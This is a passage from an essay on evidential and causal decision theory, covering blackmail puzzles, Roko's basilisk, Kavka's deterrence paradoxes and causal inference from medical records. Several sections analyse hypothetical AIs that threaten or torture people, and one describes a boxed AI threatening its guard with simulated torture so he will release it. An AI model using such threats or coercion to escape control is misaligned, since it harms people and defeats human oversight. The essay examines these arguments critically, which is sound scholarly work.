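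Insisting that the agent always leave some room for doubt does not help either. In the *cosmic ray* problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take $1, and thinks that only a cosmic ray would make it do otherwise. Taking $100 would then be evidence that it needs the check-up, for a net loss of $900, so EDT recommends taking $1, which confirms the agent's expectation. An evidentialist can correctly reply that an agent with ordinary doubts about what it will choose would take the $100, but EDT gives the first agent no reason to abandon its strange expectation.

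### When the predictor errs

In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher often makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher always attacks payers and mistakenly attacks refusers with probability e. A payer loses $100 million and a refuser loses $150e million on average, so refusing is better as long as e is below two-thirds.

The threshold is much lower if the blackmailer asks for less. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer whose program will publish damaging information about both parties, costing each $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so refusing is still better. Paying is better only if the error rate is above 0.1%. At the lower error rate, a refuser who receives the demand must lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000, knowing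 that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing under these conditions is an odd recommendation for real life.

In XOR blackmail, a predictor's errors can lead EDT to recommend refusing. Suppose the researcher in the original case predicts correctly 99% of the time, whether the system would pay or refuse, and her errors are unrelated to whether there is a scandal. She sends the demand if there is a scandal or she predicts payment, but not both. Out of a million systems that would refuse, 4,000 have a scandal, and 3,960 of these get the demand. Of the 996,000 without a scandal, 9,960 get it because she wrongly predicts that they will pay. Only 28% of the refusers who get the demand have a scandal. Under EDT, the expected value of refusing is about −43 million dollars and that of paying is about −100 million, so EDT recommends refusing. It recommends paying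 only if her accuracy is at least about 99.8%.

This is because the scandal is rare and the demand is two-thirds of the possible loss. In the termite version, the predictor asks for only a thousandth of the damage. If the chance of termites is also 0.4%, EDT recommends paying once the predictor is right about 53% of the time. A predictor barely better than a coin toss could therefore collect $1,000 from an evidential agent, usually one without termites.

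## Can a punishment threatened by a future agent give a reason to act now?

If a person expects a future agent to punish her for refusing a demand, both EDT and CDT count the punishment as a reason to comply. The punishment would come after her act, so refusing could help cause it, just as travelling without a ticket can cause a fine. But she needs a reason to expect it. By the time the agent exists, it can't change what people did before, and punishing them would only use up its resources. The best-known argument that an agent might punish them anyway is *Roko's basilisk*, which the user Roko posted on the LessWrong forum in July 2010. Most readers there rejected it.

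### Roko's argument

Roko had in mind a superintelligent AI that pursues humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure by which an AI could pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, and Roko used one of his ideas to attack another. As the Alignment Forum's page on the basilisk explains it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

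1. People may one day build an AI of this kind.
2. A highly moral AI would want people to have built it as soon as possible.
3. People who expected punishment for not helping would give more money to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future. This would make a good outcome more likely.
4. The AI might reason by *timeless decision theory* (TDT), an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, which can recommend carrying out a threat after the people it was meant to influence have already chosen.
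5. People who think about the argument can work out what the AI would do, so the threat can influence them.
6. The AI would therefore punish people who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reduce them.

The name comes from the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk.

Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Many later accounts say he urged people to help build it, an error Rob Bensinger corrects in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When another user remarked that threats of torture would attract a mob with pitchforks rather than donors, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. His premises support refusing to build the AI at least as well as they support helping, because nobody gets punished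 if everyone refuses. The argument for helping works only for a person who expects others to build the AI whatever she does.

### How people reacted

Commenters objected that an AI that already existed would see torturing people for past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He wrote that a distant blackmailer could have a motive only if people thought about it in enough detail. Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

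The ban brought the argument far more attention than the post had. Forum users couldn't explain their views, so the website RationalWiki became the main source on the episode, and its editors inferred that the users believed Roko's argument. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". According to the Alignment Forum page, there is no evidence that the belief was common, apart from the ban itself. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, however, the anthropologist Beth Singler describes uproar and anxiety on the forum.

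Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's own scenario was correct. He had worried that some unknown variant might work, and since reading about it could benefit nobody, he treated it as a potential *information hazard*, meaning information that harms those who learn it. He called his shouting foolish and wrote that, so far as he knew, the basilisk doesn't work. In his 2010 comment, he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, which mostly fits this account. But he also wrote there that the ban was partly meant to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive, so outsiders had some excuse for thinking he took the threat seriously.

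### A punishment that comes after the act

The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explains the basilisk through Newcomb's problem. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the order of events is different. Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes before the participant chooses. Roko's AI acts long after people have decided whether to give, and it could consult records of what they did. The graph is

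gift → record → punishment ← AI's policy

Intervening on the gift leaves the arrows out of it in place, so a causal agent who believed that the AI would punish refusers would count the punishment as an effect of refusing. But no arrow runs from the gift to the AI's policy, which depends on the AI's values and reasoning. Refusing could make her a target of a punishment policy without giving the AI any reason to adopt one.

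Let c be the cost of complying and L the harm of the punishment, measured on the same scale. EDT recommends complying when

c < L · [P(punishment | refuse) − P(punishment | comply)]

and CDT recommends complying when

c < L · [P(punishment | do(refuse)) − P(punishment | do(comply))]

Suppose the AI would never punish anyone who complied, and let t be the person's credence that an AI that punishes refusers will exist. If her act neither affects nor provides evidence about whether such an AI will exist, both brackets equal t. With t = 0.01, both theories recommend complying if the punishment is more than 100 times as bad as complying.

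Giving money might also make the AI more likely to exist. That doesn't endanger someone who meets its demand in full, but Roko's AI demanded *all* of a person's disposable income, so someone who gave half would help create it and still face punishment. According to a comment on LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* page, the basilisk can't exist unless people cooperate to create it. This is true of humanity as a whole, but it doesn't protect one person who refuses while others help create it.

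### When EDT and CDT disagree

One of the two conditions can hold without the other if a common cause links the person's reasoning to the AI's. Suppose the ideas that shaped her also shape the AI, and she considers two hypotheses about those ideas equally likely. Under the first, the ideas make threats from the future look sensible, 90% of people who consider the argument comply, and there is a 2% chance that the AI will punish refusers. Under the second, the ideas make such threats look silly, 10% comply, and the AI punishes nobody.

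Refusing is then evidence that the threats look silly. Conditional on refusing, her credence that they look sensible is 0.1, so

P(punishment | refuse) = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

P(punishment | do(refuse)) = 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

If the punishment is 200 times as bad as the loss c from complying, refusing has an expected loss of 0.4c under EDT and 2c under CDT, so the evidential agent refuses and the causal agent complies. This reverses the result in the penalty problem, where the evidential agent gave in.

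What CDT recommends to the causal agent also depends on what she expects to do. If she becomes sure that she will refuse, her credence that refusing would be punished falls to 0.002, and CDT recommends refusing. If she becomes sure that she will comply, that credence rises to 0.018, and CDT recommends complying. The recommendation switches when her credence that she will comply is about 0.19. Unlike in the case of the man in Damascus, CDT supports whichever option she is sufficiently confident she will take.

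Refusal could instead be correlated with a higher chance of punishment. If some shared stubbornness made people refuse and the AI punish them, with the same numbers, P(punishment | refuse) would be 0.018. EDT would then recommend complying when the harm from punishment was more than about 56 times the loss from complying, while CDT's threshold at equal credence would still be 100 times. Nobody has data showing which of these correlations exists, if either does.

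### Would the agent follow through?

Now suppose that the AI exists and that people have already given or refused. Punishing a refuser would use resources, perhaps computing power, that the AI values at k. Under CDT, punishing her is worth −k and leaving her alone is worth 0, so the AI leaves her alone. Yudkowsky called this lack of incentive to punish the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

A causal AI would still punish if doing so had some later benefit. One contributor to the discussion on the LessWrong page suggests that it might want to establish credibility. That could make sense for an agent with more threats to make, but Roko's AI was to be a *singleton*, a superintelligence with no serious rival, and would have little need to frighten anyone. The same contributor argues that a utilitarian AI might eliminate people who opposed it. If self-driving cars would save over 600,000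 lives a year, killing 100,000 opponents to get them adopted would still save more than 500,000 lives on balance. But such killings would remove a present obstacle, so they give people a reason not to obstruct the AI once it exists, but no reason to have donated years before.

EDT doesn't easily supply a motive either. An AI that follows EDT would punish if doing so were good enough news about the past, for example if it indicated that people had given more and so created the AI sooner. But the AI would presumably know from its records when people built it and who gave what, so it would learn nothing more about these facts by punishing. To have a motive, it would need to be unsure about the choices it was trying to influence, or to care about similar people elsewhere whose choices it hadn't observed.

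An agent that chooses by policy could have such a reason. The Alignment Forum page gives an example in which an early agent, Alice, can read the source code of Bob, who doesn't exist yet. Bob's code specifies that he will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see from his code that he won't punish her. If he follows TDT or updateless decision theory, he can treat her accurate model of him as a copy of his own reasoning. His policy then affects her choice through that model, although she acts before he exists.

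Let B be what the AI gains if a person complies. Let h₁ be the probability that she complies if the AI's policy is to punish refusers, and h₀ the probability if its policy is to punish nobody. Punishing is the better policy when

(h₁ − h₀) · B > (1 − h₁) · k

The left side is what the AI gains from people who comply *because* of its actual policy, and the right side is what it expects to lose by punishing those who still refuse. If h₁ and h₀ are equal, the AI gains nothing from the policy, even if the argument has frightened many people.

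### Can a person predict the agent?

For h₁ to be greater than h₀, people's expectations must track what the AI will do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for such blackmail, even if they were trying to. He also pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed it would punish them and it then didn't, because it would have their money without using resources to punish anyone. A person therefore has to distinguish an AI that will punish her from one that only wants her to think it will. Roko's post doesn't help her do this, because she would read the same words in either case.

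A defender could answer that she only has to predict one decision, not understand the AI's whole mind, and that the AI might consider the same short argument she has read. This reply has some force because h₁ − h₀ might not have to be large. If B is 1,000 and k is 1, and 30% of people would comply anyway, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point would make the policy worthwhile.

But that one decision depends on many things she doesn't know: the AI's values, its decision theory, whether its designers ruled out torture, and what other agents it has to deal with. She learns much less from following an argument about an imaginary AI than she would from reading a real one's source code. Her guess might be unrelated to the AI's policy, or even wrong more often than right. The defender has shown that it's hard to prove the correlation is exactly zero, but that doesn't give her a reason to think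 it is positive.

### Kavka's deterrence puzzles

Gregory Kavka studied agents who have a reason to make a threat but no reason to carry it out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, since spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

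Kavka argues that it can still be right to form the intention to retaliate, because intentions can have what he calls *autonomous effects*, which don't depend on anyone carrying out the intention. Here the intention deters the attack. But a rational and morally good agent can't form it, since she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Kavka concludes that it could be right for her to try to corrupt herself, for instance through re-education that left her willing to retaliate. She could also hand control to somebody vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

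The nation is in a better position than Roko's AI because its intention exists before the attack and its enemy can learn of it. The AI would form its intention after people had decided whether to give, too late for the intention to have any autonomous effect on them. The nation has a reason to intend to retaliate even though it has no reason to retaliate. An AI that follows causal decision theory would have no reason even to form the intention. Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, praised Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases of deterrence from all the others, and noted that a deterrent intention might be too risky or unlikely to succeed.

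The toxin puzzle, which Spohn took as his model, has no moral stakes. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a person is offered $1 million for intending to drink a toxin that would make her ill for a day. Kavka rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. He argues that she can't simply decide to have the intention, because our reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement among philosophers that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

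Gauthier disagreed. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Gauthier says that it can be rational to commit to an act and later perform it at a loss, provided the agent expects her life to go better than if she had made no commitment. Someone who wins the million and drinks the toxin meets this condition, because $1 million is worth a day of illness to her. An agent whose threat has failed does not, because without the threat she would have suffered the same offence but avoided the loss from retaliating. The AI's commitment would come too late to bring in any money, so following through would also leave it worse off than never committing. Even if Gauthier is right, then, his condition doesn't support punishing people for choices they made before the punisher existed. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's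 solution and the morals that Kavka drew.

Kavka's retaliation machine suggests a way around the problem. People could build an AI that punished refusers automatically, or one that valued revenge for its own sake, and announce this in advance. The AI wouldn't need any further reason to follow through. But this would be an ordinary threat by its builders, and the people threatened could look for evidence that the builders meant it. Roko's argument was supposed to work without such an announcement, relying only on the AI's good intentions.

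### Rival punishers

So far the only punisher has been one that demands help. Another might punish people *for* helping. Roko's AI wanted money spent on reducing existential risk, but an AI with different goals might resent that spending if safety work had delayed its own creation. Let r be the person's credence that some agent will punish her for complying. If the punishments are equally bad, and her act is neither evidence about the punishers nor a cause of them, both theories recommend complying only when

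c < L · (t − r)

With t = 0.01 and r = 0.009, the punishment must be more than 1,000 times as bad as the cost, whereas 100 times was enough without the rival. If t and r are equal, no punishment is bad enough.

Punishment for refusing and punishment for complying needn't be equally likely, and a defender of the basilisk could say that an AI is more likely to favour its supporters than to punish them. But the person deciding has to compare all the agents that might punish her for refusing with all those that might punish her for complying, and she has very little evidence about either group. Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that tortured people could count as friendly, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. In 2010 he suggested that a friendly AI should cancel out the effects of any real blackmail. If such an AI is at least as likely as a punisher, and could protect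 people who refused, refusing looks even safer.

### The gain from ignoring threats

In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed accepting every mutually beneficial bargain with distant agents and ignoring all their attempts at blackmail. A policy of refusing works here for the same reason as in Counterfactual Blackmail. If people would refuse whatever the AI's policy was, h₁ and h₀ would both be zero, and a policy of punishing them would only use up the AI's resources.

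He has since given an example from the *ultimatum game*, in which two people share $10 only if they agree on a division. Suppose one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair and agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have been better. When an agent demands something for nothing, as a blackmailer does, the same reasoning suggests never agreeing.

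This protects a person only against agents that decide whom to threaten by predicting the response. An AI that enjoyed revenge would punish her anyway. A causal agent also can't count the protection as a benefit of refusing, because refusing doesn't cause the AI's policy. She has to rely on the low probability of punishment. According to the Alignment Forum page, nobody has formally proved which theories in the TDT family would give in to blackmail, or under what conditions.

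### Pascal's wager

Someone might accept these objections and still worry that t isn't quite zero. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as if God exists, because a believer risks only a finite loss and could gain heaven. Singler discusses the basilisk's debt to such religious arguments. A closer comparison is *Pascal's mugging*, a version with finite stakes that Yudkowsky proposed in 2007 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. A mugger threatens an astronomically bad punishment unless the victim hands over some resources. The victim thinks the mugger almost certainly can't carry out the threat, but the punishment is so large that the expected loss exceeds the value of those resources. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip-maximizing AI that gives in to a threat to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic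 scale, even though it assigns a probability of only 10⁻¹² to the threat being credible.

Both conditions for complying have this weakness, because a large enough L satisfies them for any t above zero. The weakness is therefore no reason to prefer either EDT or CDT. One remedy is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If no punishment can be more than a million times as bad as complying, a person can ignore any threat with a probability below one in a million. The paper on the paperclip AI suggests that an AI might change its own utility function to make itself immune to such threats. Rival punishers also matter more at probabilities this small, because nobody can tell whether a 10⁻¹² chance of being punished for refusing is larger or smaller than the chance of being punished for complying.

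### Simulated copies

The AI might appear only after the people it would punish had died, so in some versions of the argument it tortures simulated copies of them. A person who cared about her copies could include their suffering in L. But the AI would have to create the copies first, which raises k and makes carrying out the threat less attractive.

A bolder version holds that she may already be one of the copies. If she has credence s that she is a simulation whom the AI will punish for refusing, CDT recommends complying when c < s · L. But the AI would have little reason to run such a simulation. Neal's predictor simulates the participant before filling the boxes, so the simulated choice affects what the real participant receives. Roko's AI would run its simulation long after the real person had given or refused, so nothing the copy did could make the AI exist any sooner. A policy-based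 AI might run the simulation anyway, but only if people's choices depended on its policy, which the defender hasn't established.

A commenter on Bensinger's post describes a more practical danger. An isolated AI could tell its guard that it will create and torture billions of simulations of him unless he lets it out, and that he may already be one of them. This AI already exists, can speak to the guard, and would gain if he gave in, so it has a clear reason to make the threat. It has much less reason to spend computing power on torture once he has refused for good.

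## Can either theory get its probabilities without experiments?

Neither EDT nor CDT supplies the probabilities an agent needs to apply it. EDT requires the probability of each outcome given her act, which she can often estimate by observing people who have faced the same choice. CDT requires the probability of each outcome if she intervened, which observation alone almost never determines, so she needs either an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. When someone makes a threat only once, the agent has nothing to observe and cannot experiment, so she has to rely on dominance or her own judgement.

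### Deciding and estimating

A decision rule turns probabilities and utilities into a choice. Finding the probabilities is a separate task, and an agent can do it badly while following either theory correctly. To make this explicit, Sjölander adds two variables to the causal graph, one for the agent's decision theory and one for the agent's model of the population. A bad outcome may come from either. He complains that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective without explaining how they relate to the objective ones.

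The two theories also need different data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for EDT it would be enough to record what similar agents facing the same problem observed, what they chose and how they fared. These are *observational data*, since the agents chose for their own reasons. CDT needs *experimental data*, from cases where someone assigned the act, usually at random. Observational data are usually much easier to collect, which looks like an advantage for EDT, but in medicine, acting on uncorrected observational data can do a lot of harm.

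### Very ill patients and their doctors

Suppose half of the people with some disease are very ill. Doctors treat 90% of these patients and 10% of the rest. Among the very ill, 40% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients die. Among the rest, the figures are 5% and 10%. The records for 2,000 patients are then:

| | Treated | Of whom died | Untreated | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
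| Very ill | 900 | 360 | 100 | 60 |
| Less ill | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 150 |

In both groups, treated patients die less often. Yet in the bottom row, 36.5% of treated patients die, compared with 15% of untreated ones. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happens here because 900 of the 1,000 treated patients were already very ill. Severity is a confounder, like the lesion in the smoking problem.

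Conditioning on treatment gives the death rates in the bottom row, 36.5% for treated patients and 15% for untreated ones. To calculate the effect of an intervention, we imagine the doctors treating all 2,000 patients. Then 400 of the 1,000 very ill patients and 50 of the others would die, a rate of 22.5%. If the doctors treated nobody, 600 and 100 would die, a rate of 35%. Someone who compared the conditional figures would withhold a treatment that saves one patient in eight.

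The conditional figures also depend on the doctors' habits. If the doctors had treated half of each group, and the treatment had worked exactly as before, 22.5% of treated patients and 35% of untreated ones would have died, and conditioning would have given the right answer. Sjölander sees a "touch of circularity" here for a population that follows EDT, because the correct conditional probabilities depend on how everyone chooses, and everyone uses those probabilities to choose. He answers that each agent first forms a model and then acts on it, and the resulting behaviour may match the model.

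### Randomisation and adjustment

A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning the treatment by coin toss. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe this as replacing the usual causes of treatment with a source of randomness unrelated to everything else in the system. In Schwarz's example, people take something because an experimenter pays them to, so their taking it is no evidence that they care more about their health than the control group does. In a large trial of the treatment above, about half of each group would be very ill, so 22.5% of treated patients and 35% of untreated ones would die. Conditioning and intervening then give the same result, so a follower of either theory could use the trial's figures directly.

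If doctors have recorded severity, a trial may be unnecessary. We can take the death rate at each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is among all patients:

P(death | do(treat)) = P(death | treat, very ill) · P(very ill) + P(death | treat, less ill) · P(less ill)

= 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225

This is *adjustment* for a confounder. It works only if severity accounts for everything that influences both treatment and death, and we can't tell from the records whether it does. For example, doctors may also be more likely to treat patients with attentive families, who would have done better even without treatment. The method also needs both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If doctors had treated everyone who was very ill, there would be no record of how such patients do without treatment, and P(death | don't treat, very ill) would be undefined.

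Sometimes we can recover the effect even though nobody recorded the confounder. Suppose the treatment saves lives only by clearing an infection. The infection clears in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, regardless of how ill they are. The death rates below are consistent with the earlier figures:

| | Infection cleared | Infection not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30.3% die | 61.2% die |
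| Untreated | 6.3% die | 17.2% die |

Within each row, the same proportion of patients is very ill in both columns, so the difference between the columns is due to the infection. Each row contains half of all patients, so averaging the rows gives a death rate of 18.3% if the infection clears and 39.2% if it doesn't. The death rate would therefore be 0.8 × 18.3 + 0.2 × 39.2, or about 22.5%, if everyone were treated, and about 35% if nobody were. This is called the *front-door* method. It doesn't require a record of severity, but it assumes that the treatment affects survival only by clearing the infection and that severity doesn't affect whether the infection clears.

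Some statisticians express all this in a different notation. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, describes an approach Dawid advocates, which uses graphs, interventions and *regime indicators* but not counterfactuals. A regime indicator is a variable that shows whether a treatment came about in the usual way or was assigned. P(death | treated, assigned) is then an ordinary conditional probability. But if nobody in the records was assigned treatment, we can estimate this probability only by assuming something about how the two regimes are related.

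### Treatments in sequence

Adjustment is harder when an agent has to choose more than once. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, gave defenders of EDT an example in online discussions. Researchers randomly assign some HIV patients to start antiretroviral drugs early. Later, doctors measure each patient's vital signs and use them to decide whether to give drugs at that stage. Some patients then die, and underlying health, which nobody has recorded, may affect both vital signs and survival. A new patient arrives from the same population, and the doctor has to plan both stages before measuring anything.

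Let a₀ be the early treatment, l the vital signs and a₁ the late treatment. The correct calculation uses the *g-formula*:

P(death | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σₗ P(death | a₀, l, a₁) · P(l | a₀)

The sum is over the possible vital signs. The weight P(l | a₀) measures the effect of the early treatment on the vital signs, because the researchers assigned that treatment at random. The other factor is also causal, because the doctors decided on late treatment using only the vital signs and the early treatment. Among patients with the same history, it is as though the doctors had assigned late treatment at random.

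To see how much the weights matter, suppose that 30% of patients who start early have poor vital signs later, compared with 60% of those who don't. Doctors give late treatment to 90% of patients with poor signs and 10% of patients with good ones. With poor signs, 40% die if they get late treatment and 60% if they don't. With good signs, the rates are 5% and 10%. For simplicity, let these rates be the same whether or not the patient started early. Then

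P(death | do(both treatments)) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.155

P(death | do(neither)) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4

| Method | Both treatments | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on both treatments | 32.8% | 17.1% |
| Adjust using all patients' vital signs | 20.8% | 32.5% |
| g-formula | 15.5% | 40% |

Conditioning again makes the drugs look deadly, because doctors gave late treatment mainly to patients who were doing badly. Ordinary adjustment weights each death rate by P(l), the share of *all* patients with those vital signs. If half of the patients started early, 45% of all patients have poor signs. This adjustment gets the direction of the effect right but finds less than half of the benefit, because it treats the vital signs as fixed although early treatment improves them.

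The g-formula doesn't require a doctor to ignore the vital signs of the patient in front of her, which one of Shpitser's opponents rightly called absurd. Once she has seen them, she can compare the death rates for patients like this one. The formula evaluates a plan in advance, and the plan can depend on what she sees. For example, starting early and continuing only if the signs are poor gives a death rate of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 19%.

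### What the records settle without assumptions

Suppose now that we have only the bottom row of the table for 2,000 patients, with no record of severity or infection, and that we are unwilling to assume anything about why doctors treated some patients and not others. The 365 deaths among treated patients are 18.25% of the whole population. We don't know what would have happened to the other 1,000 patients under treatment. Perhaps none of them would have died, or perhaps all of them would. So

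18.25% ≤ P(death | do(treat)) ≤ 68.25%

Similarly, 150 untreated patients died, which is 7.5% of the population, and the 1,000 treated patients might all have lived or all have died without treatment:

7.5% ≤ P(death | do(don't treat)) ≤ 57.5%

The true values, 22.5% and 35%, lie within these bounds, but the bounds overlap so much that they don't show whether the treatment helps. Treating everyone instead of nobody could lower the death rate by as much as 39.25 percentage points or raise it by as much as 60.75. With two acts and two outcomes, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Records of 2 million patients would make the 36.5% more precise without narrowing the range.

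CDT can still give advice here if the agent has credences about where in the ranges the true values lie. She might instead distrust such credences and choose the act with the better worst case. She would then withhold treatment, because its worst case is 57.5% and the worst case for treating is 68.25%. As a result, more of her patients would die.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

These bounds illustrate a general result. Following Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues divide questions about a system into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. EDT's conditional probabilities belong to the first layer, and CDT's interventional probabilities belong to the second. The third covers what would have happened if a particular case had gone differently, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

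Their *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that the facts at one layer almost never settle all the facts at the next. If we picked a causal model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over models, the probability of getting one in which they did would be zero. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. For every causal model, another one produces the same observations but gives different results under some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves that an observational distribution never determines *all* the interventional ones, though it may determine some. If doctors treated every patient, for instance, their records would give the exact death rate under treatment but no information about the death rate without it.

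The proof constructs the rival model. If the original model contains any correlation, we can build another in which a single hidden factor produces every variable and none of them affects any other. Observers would see the same correlations in both. If the original contains no correlation, we can add a causal effect that stays hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins for each patient. A patient takes a drug if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin lands heads. Taking the drug and recovering are then uncorrelated. But suppose the drug would cure anyone with tails on the first coin and heads on the second. Those patients never take it, because their coins don't match, so the records don't show the benefit. Giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

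The table of 2,000 patients also fits more than one causal story. Suppose the doctors chose whom to treat at random, and the row labelled "very ill" recorded a complication that developed afterwards, which the treatment made more common, so that 90% of treated patients had it compared with 10% of untreated ones. The table would be the same, but the correct death rates would be 36.5% with treatment and 15% without it. Adjusting for the complication would be a mistake, because it would remove the harm that the treatment does. To decide whether to adjust, we have to know which came first and what caused what, and the table doesn't show either.

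Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a case where giving a drug to everyone or to no one would save fewer patients than doctors' existing practice. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps these patients and harms the others, and doctors prescribe it mostly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, and about 44% survive overall. If everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. In a rival model that produces the same records, the drug has no effect, and 44% would survive whatever doctors prescribed.

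Collecting more observations doesn't solve the problem. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of causal models in which the missing information about interventions grows with the square of the model's size, even with unlimited observational data. A causal assumption does help. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

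EDT can face a similar limit if its conditional probabilities involve something hidden. Electronic health records mix a patient's physiology with the way each hospital provides and records care. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) finds that such records can fail to determine the probability of an outcome given the patient's underlying physiological state. In that case, they also fail to determine the corresponding interventional probability, which has the same value. An evidentialist who needed that conditional probability would have the same problem as a causal theorist.

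Experiments have limits too. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' models, a treatment would save half of all patients and kill the other half. In a trial, 50% would survive with or without it, as if it had no effect. That result is enough for an agent who wants the average effect in her population, but not for one who follows what Sjölander calls *personal decision theory*, under which each agent should maximise her own utility. Such a patient would need to know which half she belonged to, which she couldn't learn from the trial.

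### A predictor or a cheat

Predictors raise the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people have faced the penalty problem, with a demand for $1,000 and a penalty of $1 million. The penalty fell on 450 of the 500 who refused and 50 of the 500 who complied, so the prediction matched the act 90% of the time.

The supposed predictor may have read each person's disposition beforehand, in which case the disposition is a common cause of the act and the penalty. Or he may be cheating by waiting to see what people do, mistaking one act for the other 10% of the time, and then arranging the penalty. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but the acts cause the penalties only if he is cheating.

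An experimenter could find out which story is true by tossing a coin to decide who complies. If the predictor relies on dispositions, each group would contain about as many natural refusers as natural compliers, and he would penalize about half of each group. If he is a cheat, he would penalize 90% of the people told to refuse and 10% of those told to comply. The toss would have to come after the supposed prediction, because an honest predictor who foresaw the assignment would produce the same results as a cheat.

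| | Reads dispositions | Watches the act |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty among those who chose to refuse | 90% | 90% |
| Penalty among those who chose to comply | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty among those assigned to refuse | 50% | 90% |
| Penalty among those assigned to comply | 50% | 10% |
| EDT's advice | comply | comply |
| CDT's advice | refuse | comply |

If the agent takes these frequencies as her own probabilities, EDT gives the same advice in both columns because it uses only the first two rows. CDT's advice differs between the columns because it uses the next two rows.

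If the predictor relies on dispositions, refusing dominates, so someone using CDT doesn't need to know how often he is right, whereas someone using EDT has to establish that R is above 0.5005. When no option dominates, as with Egan's button, CDT requires probabilities for the states too.

But a causal agent has to be very confident about the causal story. Let k be her credence that the predictor is a cheat. Complying costs her $1,000 for certain, and if he is a cheat, it lowers the chance of losing $1 million by 0.8. CDT therefore recommends complying when

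k × 0.8 × 1,000,000 > 1,000

which means whenever k is above 1 in 800. The same figure applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right 90% of the time. Few people would be that sure that a stranger with two boxes wasn't tricking them, which may explain some of the appeal of taking one box. A causal theorist can fairly ask people to set such suspicions aside in a thought experiment, but an agent who met a real predictor couldn't.

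Records of Evidential Blackmail would be misleading for a different reason. They would include only the systems that received a demand. If half of a million systems would pay, the records would contain 498,000 payers without a scandal and 2,000 refusers with one, so paying would appear to prevent scandals. But if someone tossed a coin to decide each recipient's answer after the demand arrived, 0.4% of those assigned to pay and 0.4% of those assigned to refuse would have a scandal. An evidential agent choosing freely would accept this result and still pay.

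### Does EDT fail on confounded data?

In those online discussions, Shpitser argued that EDT gives bad advice in ordinary medicine. HIV patients who receive antiretroviral drugs may die more often than those who don't, because doctors give the drugs to sicker people. As he understood EDT, it compares P(death | drugs) with P(death | no drugs), so it would recommend withholding drugs that save lives. He thought a theory that corrected for this confounder would no longer be EDT, because confounding is a causal concept and EDT's definition mentions only probabilities.

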